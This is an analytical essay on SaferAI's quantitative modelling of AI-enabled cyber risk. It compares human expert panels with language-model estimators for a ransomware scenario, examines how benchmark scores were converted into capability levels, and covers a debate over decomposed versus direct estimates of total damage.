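Translating an AI system's score into a level of difficulty caused another problem, because AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system with detailed BountyBench results had solved five of the tasks that SaferAI used, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The system had solved only two of those, plus three much harder tasks, so an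 expert who imagines one that reliably solves 14 easy tasks may be picturing a quite different system.

### Nine experts, then simulated ones

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, and nine accepted. Each expert answered 50 questions, covering ten factors in the scenario that needed new estimates at five levels of AI capability. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence in that range and their reasons. After an online discussion led by superforecasters, they answered all the questions again.

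The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. At that rate, human panels for all nine scenarios would cost $90,000 and take well over a year if run one after another. The money seems small next to the damages in question, but finding suitable experts is harder, since nearly four fifths of those invited did not take part. Nuclear regulators have paid for much larger exercises, such as a US assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, that used several hundred experts over several years, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

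For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the panel. The model answered once in each of five expert roles, such as malware analyst. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, so the two methods can be compared on that scenario.

Murray and colleagues combined the experts' answers in a Monte Carlo simulation. Each draw took all its factors from the same expert, so a worried expert's high estimates were used together. Bates's simulation of AI catastrophe mixed answers from different people, so it did not preserve the link between each person's estimates.

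### What AI added

The most important of the four factors varies by scenario. In some, AI mainly attracts more attackers, and in others it mainly makes attacks more likely to succeed. The number of attempts per attacker is never the most important factor. SaferAI divides up the increase by comparing the factors' growth on a log scale. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their success rate, the total grows eightfold, which is three doublings. The number of attackers accounts for a third of that growth because it contributes one of the three.

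In the two scenarios where AI lowered the expected damage, the drop may not be real. One reason given in the language model's explanations is that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But its ranges were also often much narrower than those in the estimate without AI, and narrowing a range can lower the mean even if the median stays the same. For example, a lognormal factor with a median of 100 and a 90% range from 10 to 1,000 has a mean of about 266. If the range narrows to between 33 and 300 and the median stays at 100, the mean falls to 125, which would roughly halve the expected damage. Murray and colleagues point out this effect. It may also have made some of the seven increases too small.

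The table shows the yearly damage in the ransomware scenario for smaller firms. The values with AI come from the language model's estimates.

| | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves even the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely values of the factors, multiplied by hand | $102 million | $260 million | $590 million |
| Most likely total in the simulation | – | $103 million | $196 million |
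| 90% range in the simulation | – | $9 million–$1.7 billion | $30 million–$2.9 billion |

When both figures are calculated by simple multiplication, AI increases the estimate by a factor of 2.5. This is a fairer comparison than one between the $103 million with AI, which comes from a simulation, and the $102 million without AI, which comes from multiplication. Comparing those two figures would suggest that AI made no difference.

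Multiplying the most likely values for all the stages gives an 11% chance of a successful attack, while the most likely result in the simulation is 1.6%. The simulated result is lower because some ranges extend far below their most likely values. For one stage, the most likely chance of success is 61%, but the range starts at 10%.

Neither row gives the expected (mean) loss. If the simulated totals are roughly lognormal, their ranges imply means of about $450 million and $780 million a year. Each range is much wider than the difference between them, so the model is better suited to judging whether AI raises the risk than to estimating how large the risk is.

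### Where people and language models disagreed

The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were much lower than the panel's, sometimes by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 37 times smaller, while five probabilities that are each 6% lower reduce the product by only about a quarter. This helps explain why the panel's estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the language model's.

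The human panel had problems too. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the value without AI, which the expert may have overlooked. The panel's total was also so skewed that a few extreme draws pulled its mean above at least three quarters of the simulated results.

A different group of experts might have given quite different answers. In an earlier SaferAI study, which Lorenz and Fritz re-examined, two human panels estimated the chance that attackers with AI would succeed in developing malware, and their answers differed by 17 percentage points on average. Estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were within 5 points of one panel's, closer than the other panel's were.

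Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's models, so this isn't a fully independent test. Both language models' estimates were again close to the human panel's for probabilities and differed more for counts. But this time Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the humans of how much AI would increase the number of attackers and attempts, at least for the most capable AI systems. The direction of the error therefore depends on which language model made the estimates, so SaferAI can't correct its other eight models by raising every count by a fixed factor.

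Giving one language model several roles adds little variety to its answers. In the first round, different roles on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question, and the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts read a summary of each other's views, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Five roles on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are therefore much less informative than five experts. This fits the earlier finding that repeated answers from a small language model mostly share the same error.

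One large disagreement came from the wording of a question. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of the payment, but four of the five simulated experts on each language model started from the product, $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. The misreading had caused an error of more than a factor of 3. It was easy to find because the language models had written out their reasoning and could answer again immediately.

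The strongest evidence for language models as estimators comes from a different task, predicting one AI system's hidden score on a cybersecurity test from other systems' scores. In Lorenz and Fritz's study, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the other scores. This task is much easier than estimating how many criminal groups will take up ransomware, because the language models could compare the system with similar ones on the same test. Even so, the ranges they gave contained the true score in only 39–80% of cases.

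### What the models leave out

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume criminals can get around any safeguards on the AI. They also assume defences stay the same, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a small firm without security staff, but software companies can use the same AI systems to find and fix their own flaws. Murray and colleagues also treat the four main factors as independent once the AI's capabilities are fixed, so more profitable attacks don't automatically attract more attackers in their models.

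The totals would be difficult to check against real incidents. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is little data on harm traceable to AI. They argue that a wrong forecast would still be noticeable if, for example, a model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures didn't change. That seems right for a tenfold increase but not for a 2.5-fold one, since the average ransom payment in surveys by the security company Sophos rose by a factor of 2.6 in one year and halved in another. The estimate of damage without AI will also get harder to check as more attackers use AI, because nobody can observe how much damage they would have done without it.

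Follow-up research in 2026 has tested the estimators more than the models. In an online discussion that year, Jakub Krys, one of SaferAI's modellers, said the group was working on adding better evidence, such as tests on simulated networks and records of real incidents. The methodology was also meant to cover loss of control over AI systems, but Krys said SaferAI was now taking a very different, more qualitative approach to that risk.

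The best Cybench results that Murray and colleagues cite rose from 12.5% of tasks solved in May 2024 to more than half in late 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the best systems may well be able to solve nearly all of the tasks by now. The last column of the ransomware table, which described a future that was still hypothetical in 2025, is probably closer to the present than the column for late 2025.

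That would be a serious limitation, because two AI systems that both solve every task get the same risk estimate, even if one is far better at attacking real networks. For this reason, SaferAI had required its tests to be unsaturated. It could switch to harder tests, but experts or language models would then have to estimate the factors again.

### Should experts just estimate the total?

In the same discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic whom Krys calls Fabien questioned whether the detail improves the estimates. SaferAI could instead describe a new AI system to cybersecurity experts and ask them directly for the median yearly damage. Fabien expected this to be more accurate, especially if the experts knew more about the system than its test scores. The scores of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, seemed to Fabien to be weak evidence of its likely impact.

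The main argument was that a fixed formula leaves out factors that could each change the answer greatly. Attacks might multiply if they became very profitable, companies might spend much more on security once losses grew, governments might intervene, and AI might make new kinds of attack possible. An expert who estimates the total can take all of these into account.

Made-up responses to better AI show how much this could matter. Suppose AI doubles the success rate in the ransomware scenario from 6.4% to 12.8%, while the attempts per group and the damage per success stay the same:

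| What happens next | Groups | Success rate | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 10 | 12.8% | $205 million |
| Higher profits attract 20 more groups | 30 | 12.8% | $614 million |
| Firms respond with much better defences | 10 | 4% | $64 million |

The same improvement in AI could multiply the damage by six or reduce it to below the original $102 million. This supports the critic, although SaferAI's model doesn't ignore attackers' behaviour completely. Its experts estimated the number of groups separately for each level of AI capability, and they discussed both newcomers and the danger of attracting the police. Defenders' behaviour is the larger gap, because SaferAI left it out on purpose. (The government's bioterrorism assessment had the opposite gap, since its terrorists didn't react to defences.)

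But experts who estimate the total might forget the same things, and nobody could tell from a figure of $200 million whether they had considered better defences. The critic did want experts to explain their predictions, which would help, but to explain a total properly they would soon have to estimate its parts.

Krys replied that experts had found narrow questions easier and that a panel agrees on them more readily. Neither shows the answers are more accurate. In one of the almanac experiments, people found the parts of a question easier to estimate than the whole, yet splitting it didn't significantly improve their answers. The critic also objected that if experts agree on all the parts but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the parts, and SaferAI's choice of formula hides that disagreement.

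Krys thought such experts might instead be imagining different attacks. SaferAI could reduce this risk by describing the attack precisely before asking for the total. Experts can also interpret narrow questions differently, as the misread question about ransom payments shows.

Krys's evidence that splitting improves accuracy was a textbook that cites three older studies. One is the 1996 experiment by Kleinmuntz and colleagues, which provides little evidence on whether it helps to multiply a long chain of probabilities, as SaferAI does. The almanac questions are more relevant, because splitting helped most with large, unfamiliar quantities, and yearly ransomware damage is that kind of quantity. But SaferAI's experts disagreed widely about the number of attackers and attempts, so they may not have known those numbers any better than the total damage.

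So the critic's claim that direct estimates would be more accurate is plausible but untested, and so is the opposite claim. Krys wasn't sure whether the benefit of asking narrow questions remains once the answers are combined, and he agreed that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static.

His better argument is that a detailed model also shows where the risk comes from. Someone who thinks $102 million is too high can replace the 200 attempts with 150 and get $77 million. A security team can see which stage of an attack AI makes easier and work on that stage first. A direct estimate allows neither unless the experts also break down their answers. This doesn't make the detailed total more accurate, and the breakdown can also be wrong if the model leaves out how defenders react.

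### An untested proposal to do both

Krys said SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate in future and use the direct ones to calibrate the detailed models. It hadn't done so because experts' time is scarce and expensive. Direct questions about the effect of AI are feasible, since the survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* included such questions about epidemics.

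A basic version would also have taken little extra work. The ransomware panel could have estimated the total damage without AI, with the AI of late 2025 and with AI that solves both tests. That would have added three questions to the existing 50. The experts would have needed to answer them first, so that estimating the factors didn't influence their totals. Using a separate panel would be a cleaner test but would take more work.

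It is less clear what SaferAI should do when the two estimates disagree. Suppose the experts' median for the total is $400 million and the model gives $100 million. Multiplying the model's results by four would close the gap, but it would leave each factor's share of the increase unchanged, as if the error affected every factor equally. The correction belongs in the number of attackers if the experts expected higher profits to attract new groups, but in the damage per attack if they assumed that each attack causes larger losses. SaferAI would therefore have to ask the experts for their reasons before changing the model.

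The error could also be in the experts' total. If the same nine people give both estimates, they may overestimate criminals' interest in AI both times, and the two numbers would agree because they share that error. Calibrating the model against a direct estimate would make the two consistent, but only records of real attacks could show whether either is right.
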